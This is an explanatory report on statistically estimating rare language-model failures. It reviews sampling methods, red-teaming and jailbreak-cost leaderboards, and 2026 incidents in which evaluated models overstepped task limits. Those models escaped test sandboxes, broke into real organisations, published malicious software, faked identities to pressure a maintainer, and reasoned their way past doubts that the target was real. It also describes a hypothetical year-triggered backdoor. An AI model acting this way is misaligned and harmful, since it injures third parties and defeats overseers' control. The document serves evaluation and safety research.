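*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses importance sampling over inputs to measure failure rates on benchmarks that models have nearly mastered. It reports relative standard errors of about 1 per cent for models that fail on 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of inputs. Plain sampling would need about 39 million runs to be as precise for one of these models, a version of gpt-oss-20b that fails on 0.0254 per cent of inputs. Among models that scored above 99.9 per cent, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4, which rounded scores would hide.

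### Harmful answers to a fixed prompt

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, studies rare answers from five open models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. The researchers gave the models 313 such requests from a standard benchmark, without jailbreaks. A separate grading model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

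They began with plain sampling. Each model first gave its single most predictable answer to each request, then 10,000 random ones:

| Model | Requests with a harmful first answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one answer per request would have rated the second and third models equally safe and missed most of the requests that can produce a harmful answer.

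For importance sampling, Angell and colleagues used less safe versions of the same models as substitutes. They used a tenth of the requests to estimate which candidate substitute would give the steadiest results, and chose on that basis. With 1,000 weighted draws per request, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 plain draws. They put the overall saving at a factor of 10 to 20, and say that 500 draws can measure a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

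They also tested for two other faults, flattering the user and making things up, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault.

The comparison with plain sampling is weakest for the rarest harmful answers. It includes only requests for which 10,000 plain draws produced at least one harmful answer, and plain sampling can overestimate the probability for these requests. If the true probability is 1 in 100,000, there is about a 10 per cent chance that 10,000 draws will produce a harmful answer, and when they do, the estimate is at least ten times too high. So when the two methods disagree about probabilities this small, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong.

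Grading errors also matter more as failures become rarer. The method estimates how often the grader would call an answer harmful. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the estimate can't fall much below that rate, however safe the model is.

Angell and colleagues also compared the original requests with the reworded ones from their forecasting test, described earlier. The rewordings were ordinary and not meant to defeat the safeguards, but they often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability for Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the riskiest rewording. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor predictor of how the model will answer other people who want the same thing.

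### Reaching a rare event in steps

Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually lack. Multilevel sampling can work with prompts and answers alone. It divides a rare event into steps, each of which is fairly common among the cases that reached the step before:

P(severe) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(severe, given the last level)

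In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use this idea in a method called RareTrap. They measure two behaviours that waste computing power: answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that are almost entirely repetition.

In their test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, they started with 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens. They took the 100 prompts behind those answers and made small random changes to them, keeping a change only if the new answer still reached 878 tokens, until they had 1,000 prompts again. The longest tenth of the new answers had at least 1,719 tokens. Repeating the procedure gave a third cutoff of 8,118 tokens, and about 335 of the final 1,000 answers reached 20,000. The estimated chance of an answer that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or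 about 1 in 3,000. The whole process took 3,700 answers. Plain sampling would have produced about one answer of at least 20,000 tokens in that many.

This method saves more answers as the event becomes rarer. Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million event would take six sets of prompts, or 5,500 answers. If the prompts in each set were independent, the relative error would be about 23 per cent, and plain sampling would need about 18 million answers to match it. The real error is larger, because the prompts in each later set are derived from the same 100 prompts and resemble one another.

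Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models, plus GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they could access only through an interface. On one shared set of prompts, the estimated share of answers reaching 20,000 tokens in the open models ranged from 0.13 per cent for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100 per cent for Phi-4-reasoning, and it was 1.3 per cent for GPT-5.4. In 16 of the 40 tests on open models, at least a tenth of the first 200 answers already showed the behaviour, so the chain of levels was unnecessary.

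The researchers estimated these failure rates on random strings of about 40 tokens, generated with the help of a small language model, so they are not failure rates in ordinary use. Using a different model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by a factor of almost 60. For Claude, the provider's safety filter blocked 73 per cent of the original prompts. The results are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, which is how Eshra and colleagues recommend reading them.

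The sources of rarity also differed between models. The open models always gave the same answer to the same prompt, so only the prompts varied. The two commercial models chose their words partly at random, so their estimates reflect both unusual prompts and unusual answers.

Multilevel sampling needs a graded score, because pass-or-fail results have no intermediate levels. Length is graded, but many serious failures either happen or don't, as in Yang and colleagues' example of an agent that might delete important data. Even with a graded score, the chain can miss a rare component if the prompts that cause the worst failures don't resemble those that cause moderately bad ones.

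### Steering a storyteller towards rare stories

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) returns to the case of a fixed prompt and random answers. The researchers gave the opening of a tale about a rhinoceros in a forest to TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on simple children's stories. They wanted to know how often the next 100 tokens would be very hard to read, according to a formula based on the length of words and sentences.

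Their sampler repeatedly revises one story. At each step, it cuts the story at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest. It always accepts a rewrite that is at least as hard to read, and accepts one that is easier by d points with probability e^(−λd). A larger λ makes difficult stories more likely. After many steps, a story's chance of appearing is proportional to its original probability times e^(λ × difficulty), so the researchers can weight the stories to undo the bias. They ran the sampler with several values of λ and combined the results.

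*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* compares about eight million stories from a biased sampler with 4.2 million from plain sampling. Both sets took roughly 400 million tokens to generate, because each rewrite by the biased sampler replaces only about half of a story on average. The biased sampler produced many of the most extreme stories, of which plain sampling produced few or none. According to the paper's lay summary, the biased sampler reached stories with an estimated probability of one in 100 trillion.

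Dorman and colleagues conclude that these estimates are probably right to within an order of magnitude. When they doubled the length of their runs, some of the estimates for the rarest events changed by nearly their full value.

The samples also showed what the failures looked like. Many of the hardest stories repeated a syllable dozens of times and contained no sophisticated prose, and the model gave this text a surprisingly high probability. A developer could therefore watch for repetition as a simple warning sign, which the estimated probability of failure alone would not have suggested.

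Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also sample only from the original model, so they don't need a substitute. They use the model's internal activity to judge which unfinished answers seem most likely to end in failure, and devote more of their samples to those. The method could still miss a kind of failure that gives no early sign.

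### Finding a failure and measuring its rate

Developers more often look for rare failures by red-teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a model misbehave. A successful search proves that a failure exists but doesn't show how often users will encounter it, which also depends on how common those inputs are in ordinary use. Suppose a red team finds a type of prompt that produces dangerous answers half the time, and the model is used a billion times a day. If one use in 1,000 involves that type of prompt, the model will give 500,000 dangerous answers a day, but if one in 10 billion does, it will give an average of one every 20 days.

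An unsuccessful search doesn't justify a rule-of-three upper bound on the failure rate, because the searcher's prompts are not a random sample of real use. Red-teaming is still better for some purposes. One example can be enough to start fixing a fault, and the failure rate among ordinary users is a poor guide to the risk from attackers.

Importance sampling also uses a kind of search, but it weights each result to account for how likely it was under the original distribution. Like any search, it can't count failures it never finds. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A tester who can't convincingly imitate 2032 would see no failures, but they would become common once that year arrived.

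Hilton therefore thinks examining a model's internals is more promising. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* presents methods for estimating the probability of a failure without running the model on any particular input. This approach is so far more a research programme than a working alternative, and in Wu and Hilton's experiments the methods based on internal activity did worse than importance sampling.

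### How far down anyone has checked

Plain sampling would take about 100 billion runs to check an estimate of one in a billion to within 10 per cent. Yang and colleagues avoided this by choosing very simple events, such as whether a particular token appears in the next 50. At every step, the model calculates a probability for that token even if it picks another one. Adding up these probabilities gives an accurate answer even from runs in which the token never appears. Using about a million runs, they estimated a probability of 4 in a billion with a standard error of 0.74 per cent. Counting how often the token appeared would have taken more than four trillion runs to reach the same precision.

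They used these known values to test their own version of importance sampling, which trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often. For 60 events with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million, they made repeated estimates from 128 draws each. Typically, 95 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true value. These estimates are imprecise, but 128 draws from the original model would almost certainly not have produced the event at all. However, the training takes a lot of computing, and in their tests with combinations of tokens the method saved computing time only for events rarer than about 1 in 30,000.

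Yang and colleagues also tried Dorman and colleagues' sampler on five of the single-token events, using 128,000 samples for each. Its estimate was close for an event with a probability of 6 in 10,000 and about a third too low for one with a probability of 1 in 90,000. For the three events rarer than 1 in 500,000, it found no examples and estimated their probability as zero. Yang and colleagues had developed a competing method and did not tune the sampler for each event, but their test shows that the sampler can miss an event completely.

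| Work | What it measures | Rarest estimate | How far it has been checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful answers | 1 in 200 billion | To about 1 in 10,000, by plain sampling |
| Eshra and colleagues | Very long or repetitive answers | About 1 in 4,300 | Four cases agreed with plain sampling; rarer ones remain unchecked |
| Dorman and colleagues | Hard-to-read or improbable stories | 1 in 100 trillion | To about one in a million at best, by plain sampling |
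| Yang and colleagues | Particular tokens | About 1 in a billion | To about 1 in a billion, by calculation |

The checks reach the lowest failure rates only for the least realistic failures. For harmful answers, they stop at about 1 in 10,000, a rate that would still mean 100,000 failures a day at a billion uses a day. Yang and colleagues' shortcut can't extend the checks to rarer harmful answers, because no single token makes an answer harmful. Their models were also small, with at most about 2.6 billion parameters, and their answers were at most 50 tokens long. Angell and colleagues leave reasoning models and longer conversations to future work, although an agent's task can run to many thousands of tokens.

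## Rare failures of 2026 and what the evaluations had shown

Researchers have checked estimates of how often models give harmful answers only down to rates of about 1 in 10,000. In the summer of 2026, developers and testers found severe failures in their own test records, some rarer than that. Developers' earlier publications about the same models show how much warning there had been.

### Seven runs

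On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its own capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet led to break-ins at three real organisations, a rate of about 1 in 23,500.

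Four of the six runs were of a single exercise, in which Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. In the sixth, an unreleased research model broke into another company's system after its own target had shut down. The four runs with the same cause were not independent, so it is safer to count three incidents. That gives a rate of about 1 in 47,000, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 230,000.

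In August, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic filter had selected and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a total of seven runs in four incidents.

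Seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. This isn't a better estimate of the earlier rate, because the wider search included training records, tests unrelated to hacking and helper agents' logs, most of which probably gave a model no occasion to break into anything. Seven is also a minimum, because neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the break-ins, and a search that missed one incident could have missed others.

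### A rare situation and a common response

These rates don't show what a model does once it is in such a situation. To find out, Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. It classed faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person and breaking into a third party's system as severely harmful. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82 per cent of 150 runs. The figures for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were 31 and 33 per cent.

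A marginal failure rate covers all uses, whereas a conditional failure rate covers only uses in a particular situation. If s is the share of uses in that situation, c the failure rate within it and d the failure rate everywhere else, the marginal rate is

p = s × c + (1 − s) × d

When the failure almost never happens elsewhere, p is close to s × c. The table shows some hypothetical cases:

| Share of runs in the situation | Failure rate in the situation | Marginal failure rate | Failures in a million runs |
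|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 80% | 1 in 25,000 | 40 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 30% | 1 in 67,000 | 15 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 30% | 1 in 6,700 | 150 |
| All runs | 0.004% | 1 in 25,000 | 40 |

The top row only loosely resembles the July count, because the six runs came from three models and Anthropic does not give the number of runs for each model.

The models in the top and bottom rows have the same marginal failure rate, so a developer who samples runs at random needs about 75,000 runs of either model for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. With the top-row model, a developer who thinks of recreating the rare situation has a 96 per cent chance of seeing a failure within two runs. The bottom-row model fails equally rarely in every situation, so recreating a particular one doesn't reduce the number of runs needed.

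The third row shows why the 1 in 23,500 can't be applied to deployment. The newer model is much less likely than the older one to fail in the situation, but it fails more often overall because the situation has become ten times as common. The share s depends on what people ask of a model and on how well their systems work.

A situation can be rare because it requires several ordinary faults to coincide. If a model's target breaks down in one run in 100 and, independently, a path to similar-looking real systems is open in one run in 200, both happen in one run in 20,000. In the four real incidents, the prompt didn't define which systems were in scope and wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access. In three of them, the model had also failed to reach or solve its intended target.

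The 82 per cent is probably higher than a fixed test would have given, because another AI model ran the simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also doesn't know how often such conditions arise in deployment. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly described at least part of its surroundings as fake. Belief in a simulation went with worse behaviour here, whereas earlier concerns were that models would behave better when they recognised a test.

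A test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, is a useful comparison because no AI was trying to provoke the models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on capture-the-flag exercises in July 2026, with internet access deliberately switched on. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

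Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, or 21 per cent of its 43. The tenth was one of 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other five models had none in 44 runs. The 95 per cent interval for Mythos 5's rate would be about 10 to 36 per cent if the runs were independent, but they were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

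The two tests also counted different things, so the gap between 21 and 82 per cent has no single explanation. But even the lower figure is about 5,000 times the July rate of 1 in 23,500. This strongly supports the view that the break-ins were rare mainly because the situation that led to them was rare. It doesn't mean that Mythos 5 will attack whenever a task is impossible. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, neither Mythos 5 nor any other production model that Anthropic tested carried out the attack.

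### What the published results had shown

Anthropic's summaries of these models had been mostly reassuring. It described Opus 4.7 as "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal in its behavior", as quoted by AllThings.How. The table compares such summaries with the later simulations. The last column gives the share of runs in which a model tried to escape its sandbox (an isolated test environment) when the task was impossible within it.

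| Model | Anthropic's summary at release | Severely harmful actions, capture-the-flag | Attempts to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Well aligned, with a low overall rate of misaligned behaviour | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | Largely well aligned | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | Better than Opus 4.7 on most measures | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | Roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 | 82% | 59% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour | 33% | 0% |

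Anthropic had also reported a substantial reduction in reckless and destructive actions for Opus 4.8. The sandbox results are consistent with that, but in the capture-the-flag test Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7. If each model had 150 independent runs, the 17-point gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic is cautious about ranking the models this finely, because the results depend on details of the AI that runs the simulation. The larger discrepancy is between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, which differed by 43 points although Anthropic had called them roughly comparable.

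The summary for Mythos 5 comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in June. It rests partly on an automated audit. An AI investigator probed the model in about 2,900 sessions, based on about 1,450 scenarios, and a second AI scored every session from 1 to 10 on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Each published score is an average over all the sessions. If one of the scenarios had been the misconfigured exercise, and Mythos 5 had scored 10 instead of 1 in both of its sessions, the average would have risen by about 0.006 points.

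This failure was missing from the data, not hidden by averaging, because Anthropic had not tested any cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope. This is the missed-component error from the discussion of forecasting, and extrapolating from the other scenarios could not have reliably corrected it. Mythos 5 refused about 90 per cent of malicious coding requests, but the published refusal rates couldn't have shown the failure either, because those tests measure whether a model helps a harmful user, and the break-ins involved no such user.

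The system card describes milder forms of the behaviour, including reckless actions in pursuit of users' goals and unnecessary probing of security boundaries. It also includes a test in a simulated business of Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but extra safeguards. Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then went ahead with it. In the July incident, Mythos 5 likewise wrote that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, then concluded that the internet was simulated.

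Some published rates make failures look rarer than they are in practice. On Anthropic's internal traffic, Mythos 5 got round restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions (single responses by the model). An agent can produce a thousand or more completions in one task. If completions were independent, a rate of 0.01 per cent would mean that about 10 per cent of tasks with 1,000 completions included at least one such act. But the acts probably cluster in a smaller number of difficult tasks.

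Mythos 5 did stand out in one published evaluation. Before its release, AISI gave several models a partial record in which they were already undermining safety research, and measured how often they continued. Mythos 5 continued 14 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the earlier Mythos Preview and 1 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 4.8. AISI called the increase noteworthy but warned that models might never meet such a situation in deployment. The finding is not in the card's executive summary, but it is in the longer list of key findings, with a note that Anthropic did not consider it fully novel or actively dangerous.

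That finding resembles what Anthropic later saw when it replayed the July incident. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier. A conditional rate from an artificial situation was therefore a better warning than the overall averages, although nobody could have inferred the break-ins from it.

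The clearest case of an average misleading a decision comes from the training of Mythos 5. Anthropic made two versions, only one of which had practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. The version without this practice scored slightly worse in the alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees also found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it.

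Anthropic now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. In a later test designed to provoke biased reasoning, scored from 1 to 10 (lower is better), Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and a version trained on a broader set of such tasks averaged 2.8. The broader set differed from the one Anthropic had left out, so the comparison doesn't directly test the decision to omit it, but it shows that a targeted test can detect a difference that a general one barely detects.

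Anthropic had also drawn conclusions about severe failures from milder ones. In an April risk report on Mythos Preview, it acknowledged that the model had taken misaligned actions while pursuing difficult tasks, but did not believe these implied a significantly higher risk of serious harm, and it rated the overall risk as very low. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the model's system card, quotes Anthropic calling Mythos Preview its best-aligned model "by a significant margin" but also saying that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. A more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves, so the worst cases can become more severe even as misbehavior becomes less frequent.

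### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.) The models had been told they had no internet access, so they arguably had reason to believe what they found was simulated. Anthropic was encouraged that its research model, the most recent of the three, had stopped once it realised its target was real.

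By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The full assessment of 9 September puts more weight on the models. In it, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said it believed.

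Several experiments led to this change. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, and the copies classified 79 per cent of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such signs in only about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model's output stated that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet reliably stopped the model from continuing on the same route.

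The encouraging sign from July also turned out to be weaker than it had seemed, because a single run had shown that the research model could stop but not how often it would. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had stopped, for up to ten actions each time, the model stopped in only 5.5 per cent of the replays. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely.

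### Faulty tests or faulty models

Some observers still put most of the blame on the tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain, because one outside company had built all four test environments. Good evidence supports this view. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. In replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model acted against the real company about 69 per cent of the time, but never after a note from the operator prohibiting access.

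Both explanations can be right, because the marginal rate of break-ins is the rate at which the situation arises multiplied by the conditional rate of a break-in once it does. The faulty tests created the situation, and the models' tendencies determined how often it ended in a break-in. Removing either factor would have prevented the incidents. But if a company fixes only its own tests, the conditional rate stays the same, and it would matter again if a customer's system had similar faults.

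The AISI test also counts against a purely operational explanation. Its designers had made mistakes too, and in some runs the prompt misled the agent into believing that no legitimate solution existed. But in other runs, agents went beyond the task even though they had everything they needed to solve it as intended. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, though less prominently.

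In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's environment was sealed, and its models got out through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI's agents had also used at least ten undisclosed sites, according to researchers cited by The Next Web. Calculating failure rates from these cases would require the number of runs, which is available only for GPT-5.6 Sol. It failed once in 35 runs at AISI, which is compatible with any rate from about 0.1 to 15 per cent.

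Harm was limited in all the cases that Anthropic and AISI investigated. The malicious package was public for less than an hour, and Anthropic believes that the 15 systems that installed it all belonged to security companies scanning for such packages. Opus 4.7 had the greatest impact, gaining access to several hundred rows of a real company's data, but Anthropic was more worried by the conduct of Mythos 5. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from its own test, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm. A handful of mild outcomes is little basis for estimating how bad the worst of a thousand would be.

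The models were also running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products. Anthropic applied its cybersecurity classifiers to the three incidents from July and found that they would have blocked all three. Three incidents alone show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the classifiers miss no more than 63 per cent of such attacks. But the classifiers flagged more than 40 per cent of the model's turns in each transcript, and a single flag is enough to end a session, so they would probably stop most attacks of this kind. These results are less reassuring about failures outside cybersecurity. In the sandbox test, which used ordinary software and data tasks, Mythos 5 still tried to get past the boundary in 59 per cent of runs.

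## Ways to report rare and severe failures

Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5 didn't include the situation that led to the break-ins, so no summary of the audit could have given much warning of them. But when a test contains rare or severe failures, some statistics show them far better than a pass rate does.

### When an average of harm is the right number

A company that wants to know how much harm to expect from a billion uses needs the mean harm per use. Multiplying that mean by the number of uses gives the expected total, if the mean is finite. A pass rate can't replace the mean because it leaves out severity. Measuring harm directly accounts for severity, but if the tail is heavy, much of the expected harm comes from cases too rare to appear in the test.

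Consider an imaginary model with four kinds of failure:

| Cost of one failure | Frequency | Share of the mean cost per use | Expected number in 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 in 100 | 10 cents | 100 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 cents | 1 |
| $100,000 | 1 in a million | 10 cents | 0.01 |
| $10 million | 1 in 100 million | 10 cents | 0.0001 |

The true mean cost is 40 cents per use. A test of 10,000 uses will give a pass rate close to the correct 99 per cent. But about 99 per cent of such tests will contain neither of the two costliest kinds of failure, and their measured cost will average 20 cents, half the true value. In the other 1 per cent, a single failure will push the measured cost above $10, at least 25 times the true value.

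Over 100 million uses, the company should expect to lose $40 million, but its estimate from the test will probably be about half that or less. Averaging is still the right way to calculate the expected loss, but the company needs information from outside its sample, such as an extrapolated tail or an engineer's estimate of the worst that could happen.

### Upper bounds and worst groups

A developer can publish an upper confidence bound alongside the observed failure rate. Suppose one model has no failures in 1,000 tests and another has three in 100,000. The first has the lower observed rate, but its 95 per cent upper bound is 0.3 per cent, by the rule of three, compared with 0.008 per cent for the second. Publishing the bound therefore rewards developers for testing more.

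A 95 per cent upper bound on a failure rate relies on the same assumptions as the rule of three and ignores severity. A developer who publishes such bounds for 100 kinds of failure should also expect up to about five of them to be too low.

A worst-group score is a model's score on the group of items it handles worst, such as a language, a topic or a type of task. It shows whether failures cluster. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, as a mean over 25 scenarios. The figure for Google's Gemini 4 Neon is 8 per cent. An agent that cheated in 8 per cent of runs in every scenario would get this result, and so would one that always cheated in two scenarios and never in the other 23. With each scenario treated as a group, the worst-group cheating rate would be 8 per cent for the first agent and 100 per cent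 for the second.

The worst-group score is an extreme, so it tends to get worse as the number of groups grows. If a model fails 5 per cent of the time in every group, and each group has 100 items, the worst of 20 groups will typically show about 9 failures and the worst of 200 groups about 12. This effect is larger when the groups are small. The score also can't reveal a weakness that is spread thinly across all the groups the evaluators defined.

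### One success or an unbroken run

Two other statistics depend explicitly on the number of attempts, k. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k and pass^k = s^k

The agent mentioned earlier, which succeeds 75 per cent of the time, has a pass^3 of 42 per cent and a pass@3 of 98 per cent. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several answers and keep one that works, while pass^k suits a traveller who needs every booking to be right. Pass@k is also the relevant measure of misuse, with a harmful answer counted as a success, because an attacker needs only one.

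Gray Swan also reports the chance that a jailbreak seeking help with chemical weapons gets past a model's safeguards within one attempt. Under the independence assumption, the chances over more attempts would be:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |

If attempts are independent, the difference between 1.4 and 5.7 per cent matters much less to someone who tries 100 times than to someone who tries once. But attempts may be far from independent. If 1.4 per cent of attack prompts always work and the rest never do, an attacker who repeats one prompt 100 times still has only a 1.4 per cent chance of succeeding.

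Testers can avoid the assumption by running each item several times. If c of n runs succeed, an unbiased estimate of pass^k for that item is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The corresponding estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or about 47 per cent. The formulas require at least k runs, so estimating the chance of 1,000 successes in a row takes at least 1,000 runs of each item.

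OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises evaluators to consider the expected cost per success, because a low success rate can still matter if an attacker can afford to keep trying. If each attempt costs $2 and succeeds 1 per cent of the time, a success costs $200 on average.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, ranks models by a similar figure. FAR.AI's researchers built software that recombines known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. They then estimated how much an attacker using the software would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking.

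Finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $58 across all areas and $24 for hacking alone. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

The cost of finding a jailbreak is easier to interpret than a refusal rate, because readers can compare it with what an attacker might spend. But the figure applies to one set of tools and an attacker with little skill. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, the next attacker pays almost nothing. The three-quarters threshold also excludes a prompt that works on half of all requests, which could still be dangerous.

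### The worst few per cent

The measures so far count every failure equally. If graders assign a cost to each run, a report can also show how severe the failures are. For example, two models might each fail 100 times in 10,000 runs. Each of the first model's failures costs $100, while the second model has 99 failures that cost $10 each and one that costs $9,010.

| Statistic | First model | Second model |
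|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 99% | 99% |
| Mean cost per run | $1 | $1 |
| 99.5th percentile | $100 | $10 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | $100 | $100 |
| Mean of the worst 0.1% | $100 | $910 |

The high quantile favours the second model because it ignores the $9,010 failure.

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the mean of the worst few per cent of cases. It reflects the most severe failure only if the chosen share is small enough. All 100 failures fall within the worst 1 per cent, so at that level the measure is the same for both models.

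The difference between a quantile and the mean of the values beyond it is also a rough indication of how heavy the tail is. The exponential and Pareto distributions compared earlier have similar 99th percentiles, 4.6 and 5, but the mean of the worst 1 per cent is 5.6 for the exponential and 10 for the Pareto.

Conditional value at risk is useful because it reflects the most severe failures, but it is hard to estimate because those failures are rare. If the $9,010 failure has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in each run, a repeat of the test would miss it about 37 per cent of the time. The mean of the second model's worst 0.1 per cent would then be about $10, and the model would look ten times safer than the first. If the shape parameter ξ is 1 or more, the mean beyond a quantile is infinite, so the estimate would tend to keep rising as more runs were added.

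Many harms have no obvious price, so a severity-weighted mean gives each kind of failure a number of points instead and divides the total by the number of runs. Suppose that in 10,000 runs each, one model has 100 mild failures and one severe one, while another has 20 mild and two severe. If a severe failure counts as much as 50 mild ones, the totals are 150 and 120, so the second model scores better. If it counts as much as 100 mild ones, the totals are 200 and 220, so the first scores better. The ranking changes at a weight of 80, and testing can't show whether the weight should be above or below that.

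Evaluators can ask experts for the weights, as the air traffic researchers did with controllers. They can also publish the number of failures at each level of severity, so readers can apply their own weights.

### What evaluators and laws ask for

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm and of how severe that harm would be. But it also reduces such an evaluation to the question "did the model do the right thing?", which encourages a pass-or-fail grade.

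*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network, an international network of AI institutes, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 89 per cent, so another that answers 87 may be no better. The network also asks evaluators to say whether a result applies to someone who asks once or someone who asks in hundreds of different ways, which is the difference between a single-attempt rate and pass@k.

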